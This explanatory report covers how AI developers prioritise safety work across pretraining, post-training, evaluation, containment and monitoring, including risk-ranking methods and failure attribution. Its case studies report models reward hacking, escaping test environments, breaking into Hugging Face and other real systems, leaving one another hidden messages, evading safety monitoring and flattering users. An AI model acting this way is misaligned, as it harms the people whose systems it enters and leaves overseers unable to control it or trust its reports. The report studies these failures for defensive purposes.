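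These are good reasons to use scores to decide which risks to examine more closely, but much weaker reasons to divide a budget by score. Diffuse vulnerabilities are also hard to score, because a team can only score what it has thought to list. A weakness that needs both a particular model and a particular compression step doesn't fit neatly in the row for either.

### Importance measures

Reliability engineers can do better when they know how the parts of a system combine. They list the combinations of failures that lead to harm, give each part a failure probability, and calculate the probability of harm, Q. They then work out how much Q depends on each part.

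Birnbaum importance is the difference between the chance of harm if part i certainly fails and the chance if it certainly works:

B(i) = Q(i fails) − Q(i works)

Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the present risk that involves the part. Engineers usually calculate it as the share that would disappear if the part never failed:

FV(i) = [Q − Q(i works)] / Q

Suppose harm occurs if an output filter and a monitoring system both fail, or if the access controls on the model's weights fail. If the failures are independent and have the probabilities below, Q is about 3%.

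| Protection | Chance of failure | Birnbaum | Fussell-Vesely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | 10% | 0.20 | 66% |
| Monitoring | 20% | 0.10 | 66% |
| Access controls | 1% | 0.98 | 33% |

The two measures give opposite rankings because Birnbaum importance measures the effect of each extra percentage point of failure, while Fussell-Vesely importance measures the effect of a proportional change in the failure rate. Access controls rank first on Birnbaum importance because no other safeguard catches their failures, and last on Fussell-Vesely importance because they already fail so rarely. A developer should use the Birnbaum column to decide what must never get worse, and the Fussell-Vesely column to decide where a proportional improvement would help most.

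The example also shows why working down any ranked list can be a mistake. Perfecting the filter cuts the chance of harm from 3% to 1%. Perfecting the monitoring as well achieves nothing more, because harm by that route required both to fail. The best pair of fixes is the filter and the access controls, even though the access controls are last on the Fussell-Vesely list.

Cox made a general version of this argument in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?* (2009). When the benefits of different fixes depend on one another, a developer has to compare whole sets of fixes, as an investor compares portfolios. In another paper, he criticised the formula "threat × vulnerability × consequence", which American agencies used to rank terrorist targets, partly because its scores can't show how best to divide defensive resources.

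Importance measures require a complete diagram of how failures combine and a probability for every part. Nuclear plants have both after decades of operating records, but AI developers rarely have either. Most attempts to rank AI risks this way therefore start from a single kind of attack whose steps are well known.

### Finding the bottleneck in an attack

Security staff divide cyberattacks into phases. An attacker studies the target, prepares the malicious software, delivers it, gets it running, installs it, controls it remotely and then steals or destroys something. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) use this sequence in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* to make the clearest case for concentrating safety effort on a few points. They drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks to choose seven typical kinds of attack.

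Some phases of an attack have always demanded rare skills or months of work, which kept serious attacks out of most people's reach. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that AI becomes dangerous when it makes those phases much easier or faster, so a developer should test its models and add safeguards there. They call a phase a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of the resources for the whole attack.

To find the bottlenecks, ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated the working days and money that a median-skilled colleague would need, without AI, to repeat each phase of 13 major attacks since 2010. Preparing the malicious software was a bottleneck in nine of the attacks and took 36% of the resources on average, while studying the target was a bottleneck in seven and took 19%. Installing the software was a bottleneck in only two and took 3%. It is unclear which attacks each average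 covers, because a 3% average can't come only from attacks where the phase took at least 10%.

If AI made preparation ten times cheaper in an attack with these average shares, the total cost would fall by about 32%. Making installation ten times cheaper would reduce it by less than 3%. So a safeguard that blocks help with preparation could matter far more than one that blocks help with installation, even if the model is equally good at both.

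Rodriguez and colleagues then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early-2025 model, 50 unpublished security challenges linked to the bottlenecks. It solved 11. Its success rate was 40% on avoiding detection and only about 6% on exploiting software flaws, the skill that gets the most attention in AI safety tests. The model is long out of date, but its pattern of strengths is a reason not to test only the best-known skills.

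The survey can support only limited conclusions. Each attack had one or two initial assessors, and all the experts worked for one company. The cases were exceptionally damaging attacks, which may have had different bottlenecks from ordinary crime. Bottlenecks also change as parts of an attack become cheaper. In the example above, making preparation ten times cheaper raises studying the target from 19% to 28% of the attack's cost. Rodriguez and colleagues expect attackers to adapt and plan to keep updating the analysis.

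Ranking phases by the resources an attacker needs also leaves out the resources a defender needs to block them. If every phase must succeed, halving the attacker's chance at any one phase halves the chance of the whole attack. The best phase to defend may then be one that takes the attacker few resources, if blocking it takes the defender even fewer.

Bottleneck analysis also requires defenders to see the whole route. In *Threat Modeling for AI*, Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) draw on their work at Intel to argue that this is increasingly unrealistic. Companies buy datasets and pretrained models without seeing how they were made, and an analysis of one attack often can't be reused for the next. They suggest starting from eight kinds of asset, such as training data, model parameters and test results. Defenders would record how each known weakness could let someone read or alter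 an asset, then check which attacks the combined weaknesses would allow.

The method traces how damage spreads from one stage to another. For example, someone who can change the training data can influence the model even if the model is well guarded. The method therefore suits weaknesses that several stages produce together. However, defenders still have to write down their assumptions about what could be wrong with parts bought from outside. An inventory of assets also doesn't by itself show which one to protect first.

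### Chaining the probabilities

Quantitative risk models try to put the whole route from AI capability to harm into numbers. The most developed public example comes from SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each multiplies four factors:

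expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance that an attack succeeds is the product of the probabilities of getting through each stage it needs. If a stage has two independent ways through, with probabilities p and q, the chance of getting through it is p + q − pq. If each way works half the time, the attacker gets through 75% of the time, and closing one of them lowers this only to 50%. A bottleneck is therefore a much better target for a safeguard when attackers have no way around it.

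Murray and colleagues first estimated the losses if attackers got no useful help from AI. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks of a given difficulty on two tests of hacking skill. For one model, of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, nine security experts gave a best guess, the highest and lowest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. The experts discussed their differences and answered again. Each had to make 50 estimates for this one model, which shows why few organisations use this method. A simulation then drew repeatedly from the experts' ranges to produce a spread of possible losses.

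Such panels can be small. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, an earlier and smaller study from 2025, invited 20 experts to estimate a criminal group's chance of developing and deploying malware, and seven answered every question.

Murray and colleagues asked a language model to answer as five different security experts to fill in thousands more values. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes checks on these simulated experts, such as whether their estimates respond sensibly to a stronger attacker or a better defence. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower by as much as 70%. Because these estimates are multiplied together, the differences compounded, and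 the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times larger than the simulated experts'.

The results don't support a single priority. AI available in late 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, but none of the four factors was the main reason in every case. Gaining initial access to the target was among the most important stages in many scenarios, but in others the estimated chance of succeeding at it fell. Effort aimed at one stage of an attack might work well against one kind of criminal but do little against another.

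Some of the pattern may come from the method. In two scenarios, expected losses fell when attackers got AI. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts, whose ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than the original estimates and so left out the small chance of enormous damage. The largest increase was in amateur phishing, although neither hacking test measures skill at deceiving people.

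Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They argue that publishing the numbers is still worthwhile because experts can see exactly which one they dispute, which is hard with a cell labelled "high". That seems right, and it may be the main benefit for now. If each of the four factors is twice its true value, the expected loss is too high by a factor of 16. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report from a workshop on the subject, lists how to validate and update such models among its open questions.

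### What 272 experts put first

The largest expert survey to rank AI risks is a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025, with 214 experts completing all three.

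The experts considered 24 kinds of risk over five years. For each risk within their expertise, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments carried on as usual, and once assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective precautions.

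These were the five highest risks by average severity if nothing changes:

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

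The first and fifth risks differ by only 0.05 points, on a scale where scores can differ by up to four, so the order within this group means very little. The chances of catastrophe differ more, but most of the intervals overlap. The ranking also changed when the experts were asked to name their top three concerns among all 24 risks. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which 27% of them named. Overreliance on AI came eighth among these concerns but twentieth by severity.

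The experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, especially for risks such as misalignment, which have no past cases to learn from. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their peers, and that domain experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The number of experts per risk ranged from 34, for environmental harm, to 163. The severity scale also had to treat very different outcomes as equal, counting both a million deaths and a permanent global dictatorship as "catastrophic".

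For allocating effort, the comparison between the two scenarios is more useful than the ranking. Precautions reduced the estimated chance of catastrophe by about 10 percentage points for both competitive dynamics (to 7%) and dangerous capabilities (to 12%). But the experts didn't all imagine the same precautions, and a risk that starts higher has more room to fall. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask what any precaution would cost or whether it would work, and they describe their priorities as based on perceived danger rather than costs and benefits.

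The study also asked who should act. For nearly all the risks, the experts assigned high responsibility to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Users and the public were the most vulnerable but were assigned at most moderate responsibility.

Experts disagreed about the source of security weaknesses in AI systems, which affects how effort should be divided along the pipeline. One rejected the panel's view that model developers are primarily responsible, arguing that the weakness lies in the surrounding system rather than the model, so whoever deploys the model has to secure it. Another traced the problem to the models' design, since they process instructions from an administrator and a user in the same way. But this expert also thought that only external safeguards could reduce the risk, and that those would sometimes fail.

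So a weakness may originate in one organisation's work when only another organisation can repair it. A company that both trains and deploys its models can decide internally who makes the repair, provided somebody has authority over both teams. If two companies are involved, each can reasonably expect the other to pay for the repair. Saeri and colleagues note that disagreement about responsibility is largely about values, so further data won't necessarily resolve it.

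### How developers rank in practice

The leading AI companies mostly set their formal priorities by capability thresholds rather than by any of these methods. In their published safety frameworks, they pick a few domains and define the levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger protections. Each company tests its new models, and the protections for a domain become urgent if a model reaches a threshold or the company can't rule out that it has.

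Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in July 2026. The main domains were cyberattacks, biological risk and the automation of AI research. For cyberattacks, the three companies differed a good deal:

| Framework | Cyber threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026) | None |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
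| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025), High | Removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably well-defended targets |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025), Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general goal |

Anthropic described a possible cyber threshold in its previous framework but put off defining it, then dropped the category in version 3.0. The company still tests for cyber abilities, but its framework doesn't commit it to particular protections when a model shows them. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on the harm that would follow, while OpenAI's depend on what the model can do. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's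 threshold.

Thresholds have two advantages as a priority rule. A company can commit to them before it knows the test results, when it has less reason to argue itself out of an expensive precaution. They also work when nobody can estimate the risk, as with the biological protections that the three companies added in 2025. Anterola and colleagues later tried to derive a biological threshold from expected harm and found too little evidence to support a number, so a company that insisted on a full risk model first would still not have added these protections.

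However, a threshold sorts risks into two or three levels without ranking them within each level. If a model crosses the cyber and biological thresholds together, the framework requires protections in both domains but doesn't specify which should get the next engineer. Several domains just below their thresholds might together carry more expected harm than one domain above its threshold. Many risks have no threshold. Power centralisation and false information were both in the Delphi panel's top five, but neither is among the three main domains. Ordinary accidents are also hard to express as a level of dangerous ability.

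A threshold also doesn't identify which stage of the pipeline needs work. It might require strong protection against biological misuse without specifying whether the effort should go into the training data or the filters at deployment. Murray and colleagues object that developers who measure only capability can't know how much a protection reduces the risk, or whether it is enough. Their criticism is fair, though their own estimates show how hard that reduction is to measure.

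Anterola and colleagues want to keep thresholds but derive them from expected harm. Their calculation for cyber risk multiplies the number of attacks, the chance of success and the harm per success, subtracts the harm that would have happened without AI, and then adjusts for how the developer releases the model. Public access through the developer's own servers counts as 1. Restricted access counts as less, and releasing the weights can count as more because users can copy the model and remove its safeguards. The release decision, made late in the pipeline, can therefore change a model's ranking even if its abilities stay the same, which a threshold based only on capability would not reflect.

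Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that the values for those adjustments are illustrative guesses. The baseline is uncertain too. They estimate global losses from cybercrime at $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, while losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion. The FBI figure covers only what victims reported, so it is certainly too low as a global total. But a developer that calibrated its cyber threshold to that figure would start from a baseline about 30 times smaller, and could rank cyberattacks much lower for that reason alone.

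## Can a failure be traced to one stage of development?

A failure gives a model's developer a real case to investigate instead of a list of guesses. But many failures have causes at several stages of development, so the developer can't always identify a single responsible stage and move safety effort there.

### Why shares of blame don't add up to 100%

Suppose a model gives customers dangerous advice because its training data contain bad examples and a flawed reward in post-training strengthens what it learned from them. Neither flaw does any harm without the other, so fixing either one would have prevented the failure. By that reasoning, each flaw looks 100% responsible, and the shares add up to 200%.

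*The causal pie model*, which applies an idea from epidemiology to biology, repeats the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman's example of a lamp that needs a bulb, a wire, a closed switch, a power grid and a power source. Removing any one of them puts out the light, so each accounts for 100% of it and the five shares add up to 500%.

Epidemiologists call the share of a disease that would disappear without some exposure the attributable fraction. The Fussell-Vesely importance is the same measure applied to failures. In the earlier example of a filter, monitoring and access controls, the shares added up to more than 160%. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (Levine, 2006) points out that fractions for different risk factors usually sum to more than 100%, so blaming a heart attack on high blood pressure rather than high cholesterol is often arbitrary. Defining an exposure broadly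 enough also guarantees it a large share. In Levine's extreme example, being over 15 could "account for" 100% of breast cancer. Pretraining could similarly "account for" all of a model's failures, because the model would not exist without it.

In the opposite case, either flaw alone would have produced the dangerous advice, so removing one changes nothing. An investigator who tests the stages one at a time will find each 0% responsible. The Shapley value, from game theory, makes the shares total 100% by averaging what each cause adds over every order in which the causes could arrive. It gives each flaw 50% whether the failure needs both flaws or only one, even though the developer can prevent the failure by fixing one flaw in the first case and must fix both in the second.

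It is more useful to know what each repair costs and how long it lasts than to trace the failure to one stage. Suppose a failure happens only when the data and the reward are both flawed, and would cost $1 million in every version of the model. Cleaning the data costs $200,000 per version, while repairing the reward costs $500,000 once and lasts for four versions. Cleaning the data is cheaper if the company will soon retire the model, but over four versions it costs $800,000, which is more than repairing the reward. Doing both adds little. If each repair works nine times out of ten, independently of the other, the first cuts the expected loss per version to $100,000. The second prevents only another $90,000, which is less than either repair costs per version.

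For every attributable fraction, Levine asks which intervention could bring about the reduction. Pearce and Vandenbroucke (2019), in *Educational note*, give the example of phenylketonuria, a disease that causes intellectual disability and requires both certain genes and a diet high in the nutrient phenylalanine. Almost everyone eats that diet, so genes explain nearly 100% of the variation in who gets the disease, but the remedy is a change of diet. Similarly, one stage of development could explain nearly all the difference between safe and unsafe models even if another stage is the better place to intervene.

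### Estimating what a stage did

The direct way to measure a stage's effect is to retrain the model without that stage, but this is too expensive for a large model. In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) estimate the effect from a single training run. They define it as the difference between how the final model behaves and how it would have behaved without the stage's updates. "Behaviour" can be any score, such as the probability that the model gives a particular answer.

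Training consists of many small updates to the model's weights. For each update, the method estimates how later updates enlarged, shrank or redirected the change it made to the weights. It then multiplies the resulting change at the end of training by the score's sensitivity to the weights. Adding these results across a stage gives the stage's estimated effect on the score. Zhang and colleagues report that the method identified stages associated with misleading shortcuts in image classification and in the detection of toxic text.

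Because the method's last step is addition, it implies that the effect of dropping two stages is the sum of their separate effects. In the dangerous-advice example, dropping either flaw removes 100% of the failure and so does dropping both, but the sum predicts 200%. The method therefore can't show by itself that two stages jointly cause a failure. It also covers only training, so it can't detect a missing test.

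Tracing a behaviour to individual training examples is hard too. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) describes a test in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts at tasks. The researchers planted a response to a nonsense trigger word, then checked whether standard methods could find the attempts that had taught it. Once the model had thoroughly learned the behaviour, an attempt's fluency could predict whether it contained the behaviour, so a method that seemed to find the right attempts might only have been detecting fluent text.

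### Same data, different weak points

Chang and colleagues avoided this kind of estimation by comparing many models. They did 75 pretraining runs, three for every data recipe. They then gave the model from each run the same safety post-training twice, changing only the order of the examples, to produce 150 models. Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and an automated judge decided whether it had refused. Chang and colleagues then compared the models in each pair by which prompts tended to get past them.

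| What the two models share, besides safety training | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Data recipe and pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Most of the drop in correlation comes from using a different pretraining run. Changing the data as well lowers the correlation by only another 0.032, and the order was the same for all 25 recipes.

The result is different for models' average failure rates. The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance, the pretraining run for 32% and the order of the post-training examples for 19%.

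These findings don't conflict, because a correlation doesn't depend on averages. Imagine three prompts that get past model A 10%, 30% and 50% of the time, and past model B 30%, 50% and 70% of the time. B fails more often, but the correlation is 1 because the same prompts work best on both. If the same prompts get past model C 50%, 30% and 10% of the time, C fails as often as A on average, but their correlation is −1. The training data can make a model stronger or weaker overall while chance variation in a particular training run largely determines which prompts work. A developer who wants to reduce successful jailbreaks overall has reason to examine the data, but may not find the cause of a particular jailbreak there.

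The three percentages are very uncertain. Their 95% intervals run from 12% to 70% for data, 16% to 59% for the pretraining run and 11% to 37% for post-training order, so the data recipe may not matter most. The 19% for post-training order also doesn't measure how much post-training matters, because every model in that comparison had the same safety training. If half the models had received no safety training, post-training would probably have accounted for far more.

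Tracing a failure to the pretraining run doesn't give a developer anything obvious to fix either. Chang and colleagues repeated one run twice from identical starting weights, with the same data in the same order. The average correlation among these three runs was 0.844, only slightly above the 0.814 for runs of that recipe with different random seeds. Graphics chips can add numbers in a slightly different order each time, and the differences grow, so the runs diverged even though nobody had made a mistake. In a separate test, nearly all the blocks of weights differed by a few parts per million after a single step. By the end of one full rerun, the weights were 94% as far from the original as those of a run with a different seed.

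Rerunning pretraining would be a poor way to remove a jailbreak, since the new model would have its own weak points. It would also use far more compute than repeating post-training. One pretraining run in this study took about 745 GPU-hours, compared with about 30 for post-training one model. But repeating post-training without changing its content does little. In 67% of pairs, the attack template that worked best on one model still worked best after a second round of post-training.

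A developer that trains one model on each of two data recipes may also wrongly blame the data behind the weaker model. Chang and colleagues found that such a comparison ranked the recipes in the wrong order 23% of the time, taking the averages of six models per recipe as the correct order. Using three pretraining runs per recipe instead of one cut the typical error in a recipe's estimated failure rate from 3.4 to 2.0 percentage points.

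The pretraining run mattered about as much in even smaller models, with 150 million and 300 million parameters, but the study can't show whether this holds at commercial scale. All the models came from one family and followed one general post-training procedure, though the main result held when the safety data changed. The automated judge missed many refusals, so it put the average failure rate at 53%, which an audit corrected to 28%. Human labels on a small sample still showed that models from the same pretraining run failed on more similar sets of prompts than models from different runs did.

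### Narrow training with broad effects

Some failures arise because training for one purpose changes behaviour elsewhere, as with the models that learned to write insecure code and then gave malicious advice. Chang and colleagues cite Fraser and colleagues (2025), who found that even with benign fine-tuning, changing only the random seed shifted a model's overall harmfulness. They also cite Lu and colleagues (2026), who compared branches of one pretraining run that differed only in the last 1% of their data. The branches refused similarly after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers. They refused differently after identical post-training, so a check after supervised fine-tuning would have missed the difference.

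Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test of this kind of spillover. Reinforcement learning uses "environments", which contain tasks and a way to score them. In some, a model can earn a high score by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic trained a large model on 80 of its own environments that earlier models had exploited or reviewers had found exploitable.

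Besides cheating on tasks, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems in simulations. It also tampered with its own reward, gave advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. In the cybersecurity simulations, it behaved worse than the same model before this training and worse than several of Anthropic's public models. Someone investigating the bioweapons advice might never think to check for a flawed reward in an unrelated task.

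The experiment concentrated bad environments far more heavily than normal training would, and another language model simulated the results of every action. Anthropic's post gives no failure rates. But in a spring 2026 review, the company also flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production training mix for reward hacking, broken tasks or other faults.

Finding the source is easier when someone notices the behaviour soon after it appears. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" during training, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The habit had spread from environments whose instructions did mention one. The model was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic went back to a copy of the model from three days earlier, changed the environments and resumed training. Losing three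 days of work was probably much better than finding the same habits after release.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes a model's sycophancy to several changes combined in one update. The changes were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, and one added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI described this as an early assessment.

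The review before release also had gaps. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could affect the launch decision. Its automated test results were good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results. Leaving out the new reward, adding a suitable test, or trusting the expert testers more might each have prevented the failure.

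Others looked for the cause in the system prompt, the hidden instructions that accompany a conversation. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt and compared it with the version in use after the rollback. He found changes that could have explained the flattery. However, OpenAI says it had edited the prompt to reduce the flattery before starting the full rollback, so the prompts could differ even if training caused the flattery. Even if that edit worked, it wouldn't prove that the problem began in the prompt.

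### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several models could carry out cyberattacks, and had turned off its usual safeguards against such attacks to do so. Some of the models got out of their isolated test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training. Some tasks had rewarded models for cheating or using prohibited tools, and both became more common during training runs that contributed to the model mainly responsible. Weak containment made this worse, because from May, agents in training had found ways to reach the internet and leave one another messages through a shared internal service. The main model trained during this period and later used the service in similar ways when OpenAI tested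 it. The security flaw in training had probably helped teach the behaviour that defeated security during evaluation.

The test itself also contributed to the failure. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of these may have been impossible. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their improvised message board. The longer OpenAI let the agents work, the more likely they were to look for a way out.

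OpenAI also missed chances to stop them. An alert on 27 June led staff to the message board, but those on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over the internal service. The responders shut the service down and closed the weaknesses they knew about, and testing resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet again. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't understood how significant the messages were.

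Press accounts of the same report stressed different failures. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, interpreted the report as showing a failure of incident response. The news site CyberScoop reported that OpenAI considered the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security. All three accounts can be right if the harm depended on every one of these failures.

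OpenAI says that in preliminary tests, the instructions and software around one of its commercial products reduced models' tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of the original level. It also says that an automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked, and that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. If each claim is correct, several repairs could each have prevented most or all of the harm, so the shares of harm they could have prevented add up to far more than 100%.

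The filters that block cyberattack requests in OpenAI's products would probably have stopped the incident, but they would also have kept the company from measuring its models' full abilities. Monitoring the models' reasoning leaves the test usable, so it is a better fix even if the filters could have prevented just as much harm. Monitoring still depends on someone responding to the alert, and OpenAI's staff had already seen one alert and let the test continue.

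### The stage Anthropic missed

Anthropic had moved a good deal of effort into safety before its own incidents. In April 2026, it began a company-wide push to improve security because its exposure was growing faster than its defences. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers moved from pretraining or reinforcement learning to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Anthropic also froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month while it rebuilt its checks on them.

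On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The incidents happened during cybersecurity tests at an outside organisation, where someone had left the internet connection open by mistake. Anthropic concluded that its earlier work had overlooked evaluations, especially those that other organisations ran. It had relied largely on one layer of protection, the correct configuration of the test environment.

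Anthropic says it reassigned the 150 engineers as part of the earlier push, and that most teams had met their goals by early summer. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* says the company "is seconding" them, as if this were part of its response. By Anthropic's account, then, the incidents happened despite a large shift of effort. That shift may well have prevented other failures, but it left a gap at a stage where the models were running with fewer safeguards than usual.

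Anthropic puts only part of the blame on the open connection. It thinks the models may have explained away signs that the systems were real, and that they were too willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task. The test's designers had told the models they had no internet access, and one fictional target had the same name as a real website. Anthropic also suspects that flawed training environments contributed. It had known about that problem for months, but was creating environments faster than it could check them, and human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms.

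### Where effort moved afterwards

These are the main changes that the companies announced after each failure:

| Stage | GPT-4o update, 2025 | Hugging Face incident, 2026 | Anthropic's incidents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | None | More examples of safe behaviour by agents; stricter filtering of artificial data | None |
| Post-training | None | Wider use of rewards that discourage cheating; set points for intervening in a run | Pause on higher-risk environments; stricter rules for dismissing warnings |
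| Evaluation | Tests for sycophancy; an optional early trial by users | Alignment tests for models that only staff use | Pause on outside cyber tests; checks that tasks are solvable and environments sealed |
| Containment | None | Tighter network limits; regular automated attacks on its own defences | Stronger isolation for high-risk cyber tests |
| Monitoring and response | None | Monitoring of reasoning during training and tests; staff on call at all hours | Automatic blocking of escape attempts; wider monitoring of internal agents |
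| Launch decision | Behaviour problems can block a release | None | None |

In 2025, OpenAI traced the flattery to training but focused its announced fixes on testing and the launch decision. That makes sense if the next update will combine different changes. Finding the faulty combination in one update doesn't prevent a different one in the next, whereas a sycophancy test can be run on every update. But that test won't detect an unrelated personality problem. Letting testers' doubts block a launch can catch a wider range of problems, if managers are willing to act on those doubts when the metrics look good.

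After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI spread its effort over almost the whole pipeline. This makes sense when a failure has many causes and the company expects the next one to be different. A company might also do this if it couldn't tell which repair mattered most. OpenAI doesn't publish the cost of each change or estimate what each would add once the others were in place. If reliable monitoring alone would have prevented the break-in, several of the other changes might add little protection against a repeat, though they might help much more against a different failure.

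Anthropic's response focused more on evaluation and containment, where it had found the gap. It extended its new rules to outside testers with access to pre-release models that have reduced cyber safeguards. The rules include stating the limits of the exercise as instructions and continuously monitoring the model's actions. These measures could catch a dangerous action whatever tendency in the model produced it. They do less to remove the tendency, so Anthropic also kept working on its training environments.

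The companies wrote most of these accounts and chose which details to publish. A company may prefer to blame a stage it has already improved, or to attribute a failure to a rare combination of events. Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. But outsiders can't easily inspect training runs or internal alerts, so an account written without the company's help would also have gaps.

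OpenAI commissioned an outside review from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group. According to Fortune (2026), their analysis ran to 91 pages, but OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period includes the break-in but not the training in May, the alert of 27 June or OpenAI's response after 19 July, so the evidence about those stages comes mainly from OpenAI.

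## Does effort early in the pipeline buy more than effort late?

After these incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic made most of their fixes in post-training or later, although OpenAI also changed its pretraining data. A developer planning a new model has to decide which stages to work on before it has a failure to learn from.

The case for early work is that post-training may hide what a model learned in pretraining without removing it. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) says that "alignment is not unlearning". A model can learn to refuse a question but still retain the answer, and further training may then undo the refusal, even on harmless data. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. It also matters when customers can fine-tune a model on the developer's servers, or when the developer keeps training it.

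The case for late work is that changing it takes less compute and time. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, pretraining one small model took 32 GPUs for six or seven days, while fine-tuning it took four GPUs for four hours. At roughly 5,000 GPU-hours against 16, a developer could repeat the fine-tuning about 300 times with the compute needed for one new pretraining run. Late work can also respond to failures that testers have already found. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes repeated rounds of adversarial training, in which the developers added successful attacks from each round to the next round's training data. They also targeted needless refusals. In the final version, safety examples made up only 1.6% of the dataset for that stage.

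The GPU figures overstate how much compute early safety work adds for a developer that intends to pretrain a model anyway. The only addition is the safety work itself, such as running a filter, which takes fairly little compute. If the developer gets the first run wrong, fixing the mistake takes far more, because it has to pretrain the model again.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Filtering pretraining data can produce a safeguard that survives a good deal of later training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens (word fragments). For some of the models, they first removed biology text that might help someone make a weapon. More than 90% of the documents passed a keyword check, and a small classifier could review the rest. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword check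 had flagged, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen topic. They tested both on questions about subjects such as virology, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Before anyone tampered with the models, the two methods worked about equally well. Circuit breaking did slightly better on ordinary multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better on a harder format in which the model couldn't compare the options. Neither method damaged general knowledge much. On these results alone, a developer would have little reason to intervene early.

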